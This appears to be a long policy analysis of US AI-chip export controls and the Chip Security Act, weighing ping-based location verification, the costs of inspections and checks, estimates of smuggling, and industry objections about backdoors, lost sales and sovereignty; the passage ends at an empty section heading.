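The remote-access rule of November 2026 deleted the small-order exception but partly restored the licence requirements that the proposal depends on. Those requirements now cover several countries on Burga's list, including Malaysia and Singapore. BIS could create a new exception that lets buyers there import a limited number of certified chips each year without a licence. Buyers with US headquarters would not need it, because the rule already exempts them.

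But Burga's reassurance about circumvention would no longer hold. In 2025, the proposal tightened the limit on uncertified chips and left the limit on certified chips unchanged. With the small-order exception gone, a new exception for certified chips would loosen controls, and if smugglers defeated the security features, diversion could become easier than it is today. BIS would therefore have reason to start with a low cap, perhaps nearer 200 H100s than 1,700, and to raise it only after certified chips had been abroad for a year or two. But a low initial cap would reduce the reward for chipmakers while they were deciding whether to take part.

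BIS considered a similar trade in early 2026. Alper and Nellis reported for Reuters on 5 March that a draft worldwide licensing rule contained an exemption for installations of fewer than 1,000 chips. The exporter would have to monitor the chips, and the buyer would have to use software that kept them from being linked into a larger cluster. This was close to Burga's proposal, with monitoring instead of location checks and a software version of bandwidth bottlenecking. In Axios's *Draft AI chip regulations clash with the White House* (2026), an industry source said the draft was essentially "diffusion 2.0". According to Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026), the Commerce Department withdrew the draft eight days after the Reuters report.

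### What Congress and the vendors have offered

Senator Cotton, the Act's Senate sponsor, suggested a more modest reward in an October 2025 letter to the Commerce Secretary (Office of Senator Cotton, 2025). US and Malaysian officials could give customs priority to advanced chips with software or firmware designed to prevent diversion, and use Malaysia to work out the practical details. Most Malaysian buyers faced no licensing delay at the time, so faster customs clearance was one of the few benefits still available. But saving a few days at the border would give chipmakers little reason to change a chip's design.

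The June 2026 text of the Act, in Huizenga's amendment, calls for larger rewards but does not guarantee them. It would require Commerce to develop incentives for the whole industry to adopt security mechanisms. Commerce's first report to Congress would include "any recommendations" for more flexibility over which countries can receive chips with these mechanisms. Commerce could recommend nothing, and a favourable recommendation would not change the controls until BIS amended its rules.

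The Act's mandate would also weaken the incentive this clause creates. If every exported chip must have a mechanism, having one does not set a chip apart. The Act also counts audits as mechanisms, so Commerce could ease exports for a buyer that accepts inspections without rewarding the chipmaker. A second clause partly solves this problem. When Commerce later reviews stronger mechanisms, it would again give Congress any recommendations for easing controls, this time for chips with the enhanced versions. A chipmaker could then benefit from exceeding the legal minimum, at least until Commerce made the enhanced version compulsory too.

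Burga's view supports this combination. Burga says a mandate would be reasonable for methods that existing chips can support, such as signal timing. For features that still need years of research, Burga thinks rewards are better suited, because a mandate could force companies to install them before they work well.

The Act's supporters have increasingly presented verification as a way to sell more chips. In March 2026 its two lead sponsors wrote that new methods against diversion would "open new markets" (Office of Senator Cotton, 2026). In a letter to congressional leaders on 18 June, six companies predicted faster export approvals, larger transactions and access to new markets, because buyers and sellers would be more confident that they were complying with the law (NBC News, *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support*).

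The signatories included Multibeam, Fortaegis and GeoComply, which checks customers' locations for streaming and betting companies. NBC News pointed out that these signatories would probably profit from new verification requirements. GeoComply had already campaigned for the bill in February in a paper with ASF, *Leveraging Existing Location Verification Technology to Adapt Export Controls* (2026). Nvidia and AMD would gain far more from any extra chip sales, yet their trade association opposed the bill.

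GeoComply's chief executive, Kip Levin, argued that location verification would give honest buyers a way to prove compliance and give policymakers the confidence to approve larger deals. Vendors have an interest in saying this, but it is plausible for a new Malaysian data-centre company, which has no record that a licensing officer can rely on. If its first 500 chips passed their checks for a year, that would be a good reason to approve the next 5,000. But the June text would not require BIS to give such a record any weight or to decide those applications sooner. BIS could do both under its existing powers, for instance by promising a decision within 30 days to any applicant whose earlier chips had all passed their checks.

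## What would the checks cost, and how many diverted chips would they find?

Ping-based location checks would be cheap to run. Estimates range from under $1 million in total for several years to $12.5 million a year, and the higher figure is only about the price of 500 H100s. The staff who follow up the results could easily cost more than the servers. The number of diverted chips the checks would find is much harder to estimate, because nobody knows how many have been diverted. But a simulation by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) suggests that ping-based checks are a more cost-effective way to find them than physical inspection.

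### Software and servers

In 2024 IAPS estimated that a ping-based scheme would probably cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. This assumes that chipmakers can add the feature to existing chips with an update, and that at most several dozen standard servers would be enough to show that chips are outside the restricted countries.

IAPS estimated that each server would cost roughly $1,500 to $3,000 to set up and $2,000 to $6,500 a year to run, but called these figures "extremely tentative". Because the total depends heavily on the number of servers, the table applies IAPS's prices to networks of 50 and 500 servers. AI Frontiers estimated that good worldwide accuracy would take at most about 500.

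| | 50 servers | 500 servers |
|---|---|---|
| Set-up | $75,000 to $150,000 | $750,000 to $1.5 million |
| Running cost per year | $100,000 to $325,000 | $1 million to $3.25 million |
| Total over three years | $375,000 to $1.1 million | $3.75 million to $11.25 million |

At the upper end of the range, 50 servers would use up the whole $1 million in three years, leaving nothing to pay firmware engineers. The IAPS estimate is therefore probably a little low, but the scheme would still be cheap.

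Avellar gives higher figures of up to $1 million for the firmware alone and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the servers. Avellar cites the 2024 IAPS report for both, but that report has no such figure for the servers, and at the report's prices a network would need about 1,900 servers to cost $12.5 million a year. The higher range may still be safer for planning, because IAPS says that resisting sophisticated spoofing could take several servers in different parts of each important city, which would raise the cost significantly.

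Avellar would have chipmakers write the firmware and set up the servers. IAPS left open whether the chipmaker or an agency such as BIS should do the checking. Nvidia could easily pay any of these sums. A new chip designer with a few thousand chips abroad would find it harder to build its own network, so it would make sense for companies to share one.

### Records, buyers and investigators

A location check needs a record of where each chip is supposed to be. IAPS recommended a central chip register but did not include it in the estimate. BIS already has some of the information, because exporters state quantities and buyers in their licence applications and shipping filings. But Avellar points out that these documents show how many chips a buyer has received over time, not how many are at a site today. He also notes that the general record-keeping rules do not require inventory logs. BIS's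 programme for validated data centres required them, but BIS appears to have ended it in November 2026.

CNAS proposed in 2025 that BIS use its existing powers to require a notice whenever a controlled chip is exported, re-exported or sold to a new owner. The database would cost little. Most of the cost would fall on the server makers, distributors and resellers who had to report every sale, and on whoever was responsible for pursuing those that failed to report. Avellar warns that recording re-exports would need cooperation from foreign companies and governments, which may not be available everywhere.

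For ping timing, an honest buyer mostly has to configure its network once and explain any chip that stops responding. An inspection takes more of the buyer's time. In Avellar's version, the buyer submits its export licence, an inventory with serial numbers, a map of the racks and the names of the staff who will accompany the inspectors before the visit.

Investigators could be the largest cost, but neither IAPS nor Avellar estimates it. If a million exported chips were checked every month and one in a thousand checks failed for no obvious reason, there would be 12,000 alerts a year. At 20 hours each, BIS would need about 130 full-time staff to resolve them, at a cost of perhaps $27 million a year. Under these illustrative assumptions, follow-up could cost more than twice as much as the most expensive server network.

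BIS could cut this cost by investigating groups of chips instead of individual ones. IAPS expected regulators to prefer this, for example by grouping chips with the same buyer or shipping company. If grouping turned the 12,000 alerts into 1,200 cases, 13 people could handle them. Grouping would also help BIS distinguish broken chips from diverted ones. If three chips in a cluster of 5,000 stop responding, they are probably broken, but if 3,000 do, they have probably been diverted.

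### Tamper-evident hardware

None of these figures includes new hardware. To add a tamper-evident feature to the chip or its casing, the chipmaker would have to pay for design, for specialists to try to break it, and for extra parts in every unit. IAPS expects manufacturers to be reluctant to give up any of the limited space on a chip. CNAS (2024) was still urging policymakers to speed up work on such hardware, so any cost estimate would be largely a guess.

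Fixed costs would probably not be the main obstacle. If design and testing cost $100 million, for example, and the chipmaker sold two million chips with the feature, the cost would be $50 per chip, or 0.2 per cent of a $25,000 price. Extra parts, harder repairs and false alarms could cost more than that over a chip's life, and buyers would bear most of those costs.

Delay could cost even more. A chipmaker that held back a new product for three months to finish testing an enclosure would lose a quarter's sales of its best chip, so it would be much more likely to leave the enclosure out until the next generation. Requiring such hardware soon would therefore cost chipmakers far more than requiring the same hardware with several years' notice.

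### Diverted chips found per dollar

CSET compared the two methods that met all its criteria, physical inspection and ping timing. Jacob Feldgoise told Tavenner that he and his colleagues simulated more than 10 million scenarios, modelling each method's cost and the number of diverted chips it could be expected to detect. Inspections did not find more diverted chips per dollar than ping timing in any scenario.

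This is plausible because each inspection requires people to travel to a site, so checking twice as many sites costs about twice as much. A server network, by contrast, costs nearly the same whether it checks 10,000 chips or a million, and it can check them all every month.

It may seem odd that a model can rank the methods when nobody knows how much smuggling there is. But the amount of smuggling can drop out of the comparison. If D chips have been diverted and a method finds a share q of them at a cost C, it finds:

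chips found per dollar = q × D / C

D is the same for both methods, so dividing one result by the other cancels it. The table shows this with invented numbers, not CSET's. The inspectors visit sites that should hold 10 per cent of the chips and notice 80 per cent of the chips missing there, so they find 8 per cent of all diverted chips. The ping scheme covers 70 per cent of the chips and flags 60 per cent of the diverted ones among them, so it finds 42 per cent.

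| | Inspections | Ping timing |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | $1 million | $3 million |
| Share of diverted chips found | 8 per cent | 42 per cent |
| Found if 1,000 were diverted | 80 | 420 |
| Found if 10,000 were diverted | 800 | 4,200 |
| Found per $1 million, in the two cases | 80 and 800 | 140 and 1,400 |

Ping timing is 1.75 times as cost-effective whether 1,000 or 10,000 chips are diverted, but the cost of finding one diverted chip falls from about $7,100 in the first case to $710 in the second. A model can therefore provide good evidence about which method to choose but little about how many chips that method would find, or whether the result would justify the expense.

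The cancellation works only if the shares do not depend on the amount of smuggling, and in practice they might. A large smuggling ring can afford better ways to evade the checks. Inspectors also do not choose sites at random. If good tips led the inspectors in the example to the sites where half of the diverted chips were supposed to be, they would find 40 per cent of the total for $1 million and easily beat ping timing. CSET's result is a strong argument for starting with ping timing, but it applies to well-informed inspectors only if some of the scenarios included them.

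Chips per dollar is also an imperfect measure of success. Feldgoise said that enforcement aims to detect and disrupt large smuggling rings, since preventing all smuggling would be impossible. Finding ten missing chips from each of ten rings would be more useful than finding a hundred from one. Once a ping network is running, spending more on it may achieve little, whereas sending an inspector to the most suspicious site could achieve a lot.

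Location checks could also deter smugglers by making evasion more expensive, though Feldgoise thinks the size of this effect is unknowable. In one example from IAPS, a smuggler rents dark fibre, unused cable that carries signals without the usual congestion and detours, to make a distant chip reply faster than it could over the internet. IAPS estimates the rent at $100 to $1,500 per mile per month, or $7,800 to $117,000 a month for a line from Kaliningrad in Russia to Gdansk in Poland.

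Even the higher figure, $1.4 million a year, is only about 3 per cent of the value of 1,700 H100s. But signals in dark fibre cannot travel faster than light does in fibre, so it cannot make a chip on Hainan pass as one in Singapore. Dark fibre is useful mainly close to a border, or where the operator relies on a statistical curve instead of the physical limit. An attacker could also break into the landmark servers. IAPS cites research in which an attacker who controlled a third of them could shift the estimated location by about 700 km.

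Feldgoise compares chip smuggling to an iceberg and says it matters a great deal whether 50 or 90 per cent of it is hidden. If all of the roughly 157,000 chips in the allegations that Epoch AI added up were diverted, the total number of diverted chips would be about 314,000 with 50 per cent hidden and 1.6 million with 90 per cent hidden. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2026), questions remained unanswered after Nvidia's chief executive testified to the Senate on 3 December.

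BIS could reduce this uncertainty by checking a random sample of exported chips. If owners could not account for 50 out of 1,000, BIS could estimate that about 5 per cent of all exported chips were missing, with a margin of error of about 1.4 percentage points. BIS would first need a good list of exported chips to sample from, and some of the 50 would have innocent explanations, but it would still learn more from the sample than from another model built on indictments.

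### Ten methods for the next year or so

In August 2026 IAPS published a list of ten methods that Avellar thinks could work within about a year. Avellar assigns them to BIS, exporters, or independent auditors accredited by BIS. Exporters could run their checks voluntarily, or BIS could make them a condition of export. The ratings in the table are Avellar's.

| Method | Who would run it | Effectiveness |
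|---|---|---|
| Tracing a sample of chips through export documents | Exporter, auditor or BIS | Low |
| On-site inspection | Auditor or BIS | High |
| Inspection through fixed video cameras | Auditor or BIS | Medium |
| Video tour directed by an auditor | Auditor or BIS | Medium |
| Request to send in randomly chosen chips | BIS or auditor chooses; buyer sends | High |
| Ping-based location verification | Chipmaker builds; BIS asks exporter or buyer to start a check | High |
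| Deeper checks on who owns and controls a buyer | Exporter or auditor | Medium |
| Audit of the exporter's customer checks | Auditor, with review by BIS | Medium |
| Comparing a customer's stated use with its business | Auditor, using declarations from exporter or cloud company | Low |
| Audit of the computing power a cloud company rents out | Cloud company reports to auditor or BIS | Medium |

The ratings are Avellar's judgements, not test results. A "high" rating is supposed to mean that even well-funded buyers with links to a government would find a method hard to evade. That seems generous for ping timing, since Avellar also says dark fibre or a hacked server could defeat it. Avellar judged cost qualitatively too, so the menu does not show how many chips each method would find per dollar.

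Sending in chips is the least familiar of the highly rated methods. It works because a small random sample can expose a dishonest buyer. If a buyer has diverted a share f of its chips and BIS asks for n of them, the chance that at least one is missing is approximately:

P = 1 − (1 − f)^n

If the buyer has diverted 10 per cent of its chips, a request for 20 chips has an 88 per cent chance of including a missing one. If it has diverted all of them, one request is enough. But if it has diverted only 1 per cent, a request for 20 will miss the diversion about four times in five. The method is therefore better at detecting shell companies that pass on everything they buy than large data centres that lose a few chips to a dishonest employee.

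US embassies would need secure storage for the chips and staff who can recognise a fake. Avellar suggests limiting the expense by starting in a few places with a high risk of diversion, such as Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia. BIS could also lend the buyer a replacement chip during the check.

Many of the methods could use accredited auditors, but no accreditation system exists yet. Auditors would let BIS, a small agency, check far more sites without hiring many more inspectors. But the Supermicro defendants allegedly arranged for a "friendly" auditor, so it matters who chooses and pays the auditor. BIS could assign auditors at random from an approved list and charge the exporter a standard fee.

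Avellar recommends combining the methods. Ping timing would run continuously, occasional video checks would confirm the results, and inspectors would visit only high-risk buyers and sites with unexplained results. This is probably the best use of a small staff, and BIS could write it into a licence as a sequence of duties, with each failed check leading to a more demanding one.

### What a perfect location check would miss

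Even if every chip reported its exact position and nobody could fake it, a location check would not show who was using the chip. A chip in Singapore, for example, could be running cloud services for a US company or training models for an intermediary with ties to China (Tech Policy Press, *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage*). The rule of November 2026 addresses rentals to Chinese companies separately, by placing "significantly more scrutiny" on sales to third-party data centres (CyberScoop, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, 2026).

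Usage records are more helpful here. For the audit of cloud companies, Avellar would add up the computing work that each customer has received:

operations = peak rate of one chip × share of it in use × seconds × number of chips

A customer that rents 1,000 H100s for 30 days and uses 40 per cent of their capacity performs about 2 × 10^24 eight-bit operations. An auditor could check this total against the customer's bills. But the customer could split its work among several providers, so Avellar thinks the providers would need to share information.

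An approved buyer can also be acting for somebody else. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026) uses Chinese government records, trade data and company records to study how restricted Nvidia chips reach China. Part of it traces the ownership of a company that imported $4.6 billion of chips and was already under US scrutiny. If such a company kept its chips at the declared address, they would pass every location check, whoever controlled the company. The customer and ownership checks on Avellar's menu are meant to address this, but a complicated enough corporate structure can defeat them too.

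Another gap is chips already abroad. Avellar notes that Nvidia's own location software will reportedly appear first on its Blackwell generation. Much of the estimated smuggling in 2024 and 2025 involved earlier chips. Extending the checks to older chips would help only with those that still have an honest owner, because whoever holds a smuggled chip has no reason to install an update that would reveal it. BIS could ask the original buyers to account for the other chips, but many of those buyers were shell companies that no longer exist.

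Inspections have a similar weakness, because inspectors can visit only the sites they know about. Avellar writes that the International Atomic Energy Agency failed to detect Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme in the late 1980s and early 1990s partly because it relied on inspecting particular facilities. The agency later began using much broader information about each country. BIS would likewise have to combine location checks with trade records, company records and tips.

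### Acting on an alert

A failed location check gives investigators a lead, but does not by itself recover a chip or stop a smuggler. A smuggled chip will usually stop responding, so BIS would learn which buyer to question but not where the chip had gone. If the chip is in China, BIS has no practical way to get it back. Avellar says the methods are designed to detect violations, and need follow-up investigations and penalties to have an effect. AI Frontiers warned in 2025 that BIS, which it called "sorely underfunded", might struggle to investigate and penalise violations even with good location data.

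An alert is still much more useful than most of the evidence BIS has now. The mismatch between Chinese and Malaysian customs records, for instance, suggests a smuggling route but does not identify a smuggler. If a chip does not respond, BIS could use its serial number to trace it to an exporter, a buyer and a delivery date.

The main benefit of the checks would be stopping further shipments. Company-1, the buyer in the Supermicro case, ordered about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025, or roughly $100 million a month on average. If its first servers had failed a required check with a landmark server and BIS had stopped deliveries after six months, about $1.9 billion of orders would have gone unfilled. The same alert two years later would have helped prosecutors but kept hardly any chips out of China.

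BIS should receive the alerts directly, or at least at the same time as the exporter. The Supermicro defendants allegedly got the compliance staff's holds lifted, and they might also have suppressed alerts that went only to the company.

Telling the exporter has some value even if BIS does nothing, because it affects the exporter's liability. Avellar explains that Nvidia and the server makers are not normally responsible for what happens after a distributor or reseller sells a chip on, unless they knew that the reseller intended to divert it. But an exporter that sees a warning sign must make enquiries and may not deliberately avoid finding out more. An exporter that knew 2,000 of a customer's chips had stopped responding would take a real legal risk by sending more.

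BIS could use licence conditions to rely less on its own staff for follow-up. A licence could require shipments to a buyer to stop automatically if failed checks on more than a small share of its chips remain unexplained after 30 days, and allow them to resume once an inspector has seen those chips. Honest buyers would then have a strong reason to explain failures quickly, and investigators could concentrate on buyers that never tried to explain them.

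## What do chipmakers and buyers object to, and how do supporters reply?

Chipmakers argue that compulsory location checks may not work, could make chips less secure and would push foreign buyers towards Chinese suppliers. They also say buyers will resent US oversight of machines in their own countries. Most of the evidence about buyers' worries comes from companies that sell to them, and the main exception is evidence from the Chinese government.

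Some of these disputes are about facts. A trial could show how often compliant chips fail a check, and sales records could show whether buyers switch suppliers. Other disputes are about values, so people who agree on the facts could still disagree about how much control the US government should keep over chips after a foreign company buys them, or whether to act before the technology is proven.

### Feasibility

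The Semiconductor Industry Association, the US chip industry's trade association, whose members include Nvidia, publicly opposed the Chip Security Act in March 2026. In the *SIA Statement on Chip Security Act* (2026), its chief executive, John Neuffer, rejected "blanket mandates for new, untested, and potentially infeasible on-chip mechanisms" and said the association would work with Congress on other ways to stop diversion.

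This objection applies more to the original May 2025 bill than to later drafts. Drafts since July 2025 have accepted audits of a buyer's site, which are clearly feasible and require no feature on the chip. The objection still applies to ping-based location verification, which Commerce could require.

Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who cosponsors the bill, has given a very different account of Nvidia's position. In November 2026 he told MIT Technology Review that when technical safeguards came up, Nvidia's reaction was "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026). Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that the people involved had been working with Foster on technical questions. Foster added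 that they "never put anything in writing". Nvidia did not respond when MIT Technology Review asked it to confirm the account.

Foster used to be a particle physicist and has designed computer chips, so a misunderstanding seems unlikely, though Foster also wants the bill to pass. In 2025 Foster told Reuters that much of the tracking technology was already built into Nvidia's chips, and independent experts agreed. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, an advocacy group's rebuttal of industry objections, also quotes Nvidia as saying that software-based location verification is "technically feasible to develop".

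Foster and the industry association could both be right, because a feature can be possible to build and still be untested. The prototype on H100s showed that a chip can answer a timed challenge, but not how the method performs with hundreds of thousands of chips whose owners may want to cheat. The Action Fund says timing can place a chip within about 50 miles (80 km), which is optimistic for places without a landmark server nearby.

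Critics also say the checks are easy to fool. CSIS describes their argument that a smuggler could use a virtual private network or a proxy, which hide the origin of traffic by routing it through another computer. This would defeat a check based on the chip's internet address, but a timing check measures the whole journey, so a detour slows the reply and makes the chip look farther away. Dorsey (2026) argues in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, written for the conservative Heritage Foundation, that an attacker can add delay but not remove it.

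The exception is if an attacker extracts a chip's secret key. A computer in Singapore could then answer quickly for a chip in Shanghai. The dispute about spoofing is therefore largely about how hard the key is to extract, which outsiders cannot yet judge.

CSIS also reports that critics warn a major design change takes two to three years, and it puts the cost of designing a leading AI chip at over $500 million. These figures matter for tamper-resistant hardware but not for location checks that need only new software. A more relevant objection to those checks is that the largest cloud companies rarely run all their chips at once, so many legitimately held chips would miss a check. Commerce could allow for this by letting owners declare chips idle and inspecting a few of them.

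The remaining disagreement is about how much testing the technology needs before Congress requires it. According to the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, trade associations want it "validated at a global deployment scale" first. The fund calls this a catch-22, because nobody can validate a system at that scale without deploying it. CSIS wants the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to review the technology before any requirement, while the fund considers further study a delaying tactic.

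BIS could make timing checks a licence condition for some of the Malaysian and Singaporean buyers that have needed licences since November 2026, and publish the failure rates after six months. Congress would then know much more about whether the method works at scale, and a failed trial would inconvenience only a few companies.

### Backdoors and kill switches

Nvidia makes its fullest case against built-in controls in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, published in August 2025. The company argues that a kill switch or a backdoor (a hidden way into a system) creates a single point of failure, because anyone who steals or discovers the means of access could attack every chip that has it. Nvidia says good security instead uses several layers of protection, so that one flaw cannot bring down the whole system.

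Nvidia compares a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the customer's parking brake. It also argues that it would be strange for a government to require a new security flaw, since governments and companies normally rush to remove them, as they did after researchers found the Spectre and Meltdown flaws in ordinary processors. Nvidia lists medical scanners and air-traffic radar among the systems at risk, but the bill's June 2026 text covers only products designed or marketed for data centres.

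The argument against kill switches is strong. Supporters of the bill mostly accept it, but reply that a location check is different. The timed exchange gives a landmark server no way to read the chip's data, slow the chip down or turn it off.

Nvidia also compares built-in controls to the Clipper Chip, an encryption device that the National Security Agency introduced in 1993. The chip encrypted users' communications but let the government obtain the decryption keys, an arrangement called key escrow. Researchers found serious flaws in the system, and the government abandoned it after a backlash.

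The Clipper comparison fits ping timing poorly. Clipper's escrowed keys could decrypt private messages. In a location check, the secret key never leaves the chip, and the server needs only a matching public key to check the signature. A thief who copied everything on a landmark server could not use it to read customers' data or control their chips. The Action Fund adds that Clipper needed new hardware and relied on secret algorithms, whereas a location check could run on existing chips and be open to inspection. Such inspection would depend on chipmakers publishing how their checks work.

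A better argument for Nvidia is that one control may lead to another. The Action Fund says the bill forbids kill switches, but the bill's exclusions only prevent the Act itself from being read as requiring them. According to Bot Mutiny, Foster plans a stricter bill for 2027, under which advanced chips would need a licence to operate and could not connect until someone had verified that licence. Whoever issued the licences could disable a chip by refusing to renew its licence. A government that already had the servers for ping timing and a register of chips would find it easier to introduce operating licences, though ping timing does not lead inevitably to them.

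Nvidia accepts optional software that the user controls, and supporters cite this as a concession. A compulsory location check would fall between such software and a secret backdoor. The owner could block the check but not forge its result, and blocking it would have consequences, so the owner would lose some choice. Whether that is acceptable is a question of values that better engineering would not settle.

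### What risk a location service would add

The Decoder reports that software experts told Reuters location checks were possible without compromising security. Whether the checks compromise security depends on how companies build them, and even a well-designed service would add some risk.

The first risk is a bug in the new software, which would have to accept messages from outside the data centre. A mistake in handling those messages could let an attacker in. Chips that support attestation already answer similar challenges, so the additional risk should be fairly small for customers who use that feature. It would be greater for operators who have kept it switched off. Chipmakers could reduce the risk by accepting only short messages in a fixed format and by letting outside researchers examine the code.

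The records might be a bigger problem, because a register showing where thousands of advanced chips are would be useful to spies, thieves and saboteurs. Joseph Hoefer, a government relations strategist, warned in Tech Policy Press that tracking could create a "global digital footprint" that reveals sensitive sites. BIS could limit the damage from a leak by storing only the country and the result of each check, and keeping exact addresses in a separate system.

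An attacker might also want chips to fail their checks. If BIS stopped shipments to any buyer whose chips did not respond, someone could disrupt a buyer's business by blocking its connection to the landmark servers, without needing physical access to the chips. Giving buyers time to explain failures, such as 30 days, would make this attack much less useful.

### Lost sales

In a September 2025 letter, the Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), which represents 80 technology companies, predicted that Chinese chipmakers would respond to a mandate by advertising their products as "tracking-free" (ITI, 2025). The letter urged Congress to support a study of location verification instead. In June 2026, Mike Flynn told senators on ITI's behalf that a mandate would create the impression of growing US government control over American AI technology (Flynn, 2026).

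Flynn accepts that companies may have valid commercial reasons to verify location, and calls allies' existing fears about US technology "unfounded". The objection is therefore mainly about what buyers would believe. Even a false belief can reduce sales, and a company cannot easily disprove suspicions about its firmware.

On 31 July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged "backdoor safety risks" in the H20, a chip it designed for the Chinese market. In a statement translated in heise online's *"Sophisticated" backdoors*, the regulator cited US lawmakers' demands for tracking and claimed American experts had revealed that tracking and remote shutdown were "mature" technologies in Nvidia's chips. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors, Fortune (2025) reported.

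The episode partly supports both sides. The proposal in Congress gave Beijing an accusation to use, but no law yet required the features, so dropping the bill would not stop such accusations. China's regulator has its own reasons to discourage purchases of American chips, including the government's wish to build up domestic suppliers, so its reaction is a poor guide to what a company in Malaysia or Brazil would do.

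There is little evidence from actual purchases. Six months after the summons, China allowed three of its largest technology companies to buy Nvidia's more powerful H200, according to a Reuters report cited by the Washington Examiner. Suspicion of American chips evidently did not outweigh the need for them. However, the H200s did not come with a compulsory location check, so the decision does not show how buyers would react to one.

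Smuggling also shows strong Chinese demand for Nvidia's chips. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit research group, found that restricted Nvidia chips still reach China through channels including university purchases and South-East Asian trade routes. Buyers who go to this trouble do not seem to consider domestic chips an adequate substitute. But nobody is tracking smuggled chips, so this evidence does not show that the same buyers would accept location checks.

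Critics cite other markets as evidence of how foreign customers might respond. CSIS points to Spain, Portugal and Switzerland, which cancelled or reconsidered purchases of the American F-35 fighter jet partly because they worried that the US could control it through its software. Cost and a wish for independence also played a part, so it is unclear how much the software mattered. CSIS also says the Clipper Chip gave European and Asian companies a chance to market their alternatives as more private.

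Flynn's example is a European Union proposal to assess whether Europe relies too heavily on foreign cloud services, which Flynn attributes to fears of an American "kill switch". In *Europe's Tech Sovereignty Gamble* (2026), Heiber, Torres and Bradley of the US Chamber of Commerce warn that Europe's proposed CADA legislation could sideline US cloud and AI companies. The fears of a kill switch arose without a chip-tracking law. They suggest that Europeans would be suspicious of a mandate, but they don't show how many sales would be lost.

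Buyers who want to avoid American tracking also need another supplier. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *Why America Needs the Chip Security Act* puts Huawei's output at 200,000 AI chips a year, against an estimated Chinese demand of 1.8 million for the H20 alone. On those figures, Huawei could not supply its home market, let alone buyers elsewhere. But its output can grow, so a law that did little harm to American sales in 2027 might do more by 2032.

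Supporters say verification would increase sales. Burga and the Action Fund both argue that reliable checks could let BIS approve more sales to countries it now treats with caution because of smuggling.

This reply became stronger when the November 2026 licence requirements took effect. A Malaysian company facing a months-long wait for a licence might gladly accept a monthly location check if it led to approval in weeks, though the June text would not require BIS to offer faster approval. A Swedish buyer that can already get chips easily would gain little.

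Companies could measure how strongly buyers object to a location check by offering the same chip with and without one and seeing how large a discount, if any, buyers demand for accepting the check. Deciding how many lost sales a given reduction in smuggling is worth would still require judgement.

### Privacy and sovereignty

A timing check needs to reveal to the server only which chip replied, when, and roughly how far away it could be, not what the chip is computing. The Action Fund points out that operators already monitor each chip's temperature and power use, and that patterns in power use could reveal when a company is training a model. A monthly location check would reveal far less than this monitoring does.

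More intrusive checks are possible, however. Shortly before the House committee's vote in March 2026, Flynn objected in DQIndia's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act* that the latest version of the bill raised the possibility of "workload verification methods", which would examine the tasks a chip performs. A foreign ministry or a bank might accept an American check on where its chips are but reject one on how it uses them. To gain buyers' trust, Congress or BIS could rule out such methods for routine export checks.

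Supporters' assurances about who would hold the data go beyond what the bill guarantees. The Action Fund says location data would stay with companies, which would notify the authorities only if they had credible evidence of diversion or tampering. But according to CSIS, the May 2025 bill would have let Commerce monitor the use of exported chips and collect data from exporters. The June 2026 text would let Commerce keep a register of chips and their users, so buyers could not assume that the US government would receive data only when there was evidence of a problem.

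Laws that restrict sending data abroad could also cause difficulties, because an operator could face a US duty to report information that local law forbids it to send. When the Chinese regulator summoned Nvidia, it cited China's laws on network security, data security and personal information. A chip's serial number and response time would not normally identify a person, so ordinary privacy rules may matter less than rules protecting important infrastructure or government systems, though this would differ by country.

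A landmark server in the buyer's country might help. It could do the timing, keep the detailed measurements there and send BIS only a signed result for each chip. BIS would have to be sure that the host government could not tamper with the server. A trusted local company could run it under audit, but a government that objects to any American oversight would probably reject that too.

Another approach lets a data centre's owner show that its machines are still together without disclosing where they are. In an example described by Semiconductor Engineering, the machines regularly check that their neighbours are still present. A smuggler would have to move the whole group, which is hard for an established data centre. The method would do little about servers that go straight from a warehouse to China, because they were never part of such a group.

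Chips in data centres with no internet connection could not respond to a landmark server. The Action Fund replies that the bill also accepts on-site audits and company declarations. Isolated sites could therefore comply, but secure government facilities may object more to an inspector's visit than to a remote check. For the most sensitive sites, Commerce might have to accept inspectors from the host country.

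### Too weak, too slow or the wrong tool

Nvidia disputes that chip diversion is a serious problem. In October 2026 it told MIT Technology Review that governments and the media had found "insignificant" diversion, a "drop in the bucket" compared with the computing power China already has. Epoch AI's median estimate suggests a much larger problem, with smuggled chips making up about a third of China's AI computing power. But much of that total is an estimate of undetected smuggling, while Nvidia was referring to diversion that others had found.

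Other critics accept that smuggling is serious but think location checks are the wrong response. Hoefer argues that honest companies would bear the costs while experienced smugglers kept using shell companies and complicated financing. Flynn wants Congress to strengthen BIS instead, and supports raising its budget by $215 million, or about 90 per cent, for fiscal year 2027. CSIS similarly favours more investigators, better intelligence and closer work with foreign customs agencies.

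More investigators would make location checks more useful, because someone has to follow up on the alerts. Honest companies would bear most of the routine cost, as Hoefer says, but replies from their chips would let investigators concentrate on everyone else. The bill's lead sponsors conceded in a March 2026 letter, published by Senator Tom Cotton's office, that "no tool is foolproof". A tool that exposed some large smuggling rings could still be worth having.

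Rehman objects that the bill requires too little, and wants short-notice inspections and a compulsory register of chips. Rehman fears that AI could become catastrophically dangerous before the first mechanisms are due, around December 2027, and thinks a register could later help countries verify a treaty on AI. Someone who shares Rehman's fear will tolerate more false alarms and lost sales than someone who sees smuggling mainly as a commercial and military problem.

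A stricter bill would also strengthen some of the buyers' objections. Short-notice inspections would be more intrusive, and a compulsory register would give Washington more information about foreign data centres. Foster's operating licence would be the strictest measure, because it could stop a smuggled chip from working instead of only reporting it missing. But it would also give the licensing authority the kind of remote control over customers' machines that Nvidia warned about in 2025.

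## What have chipmakers built before any law obliged them?

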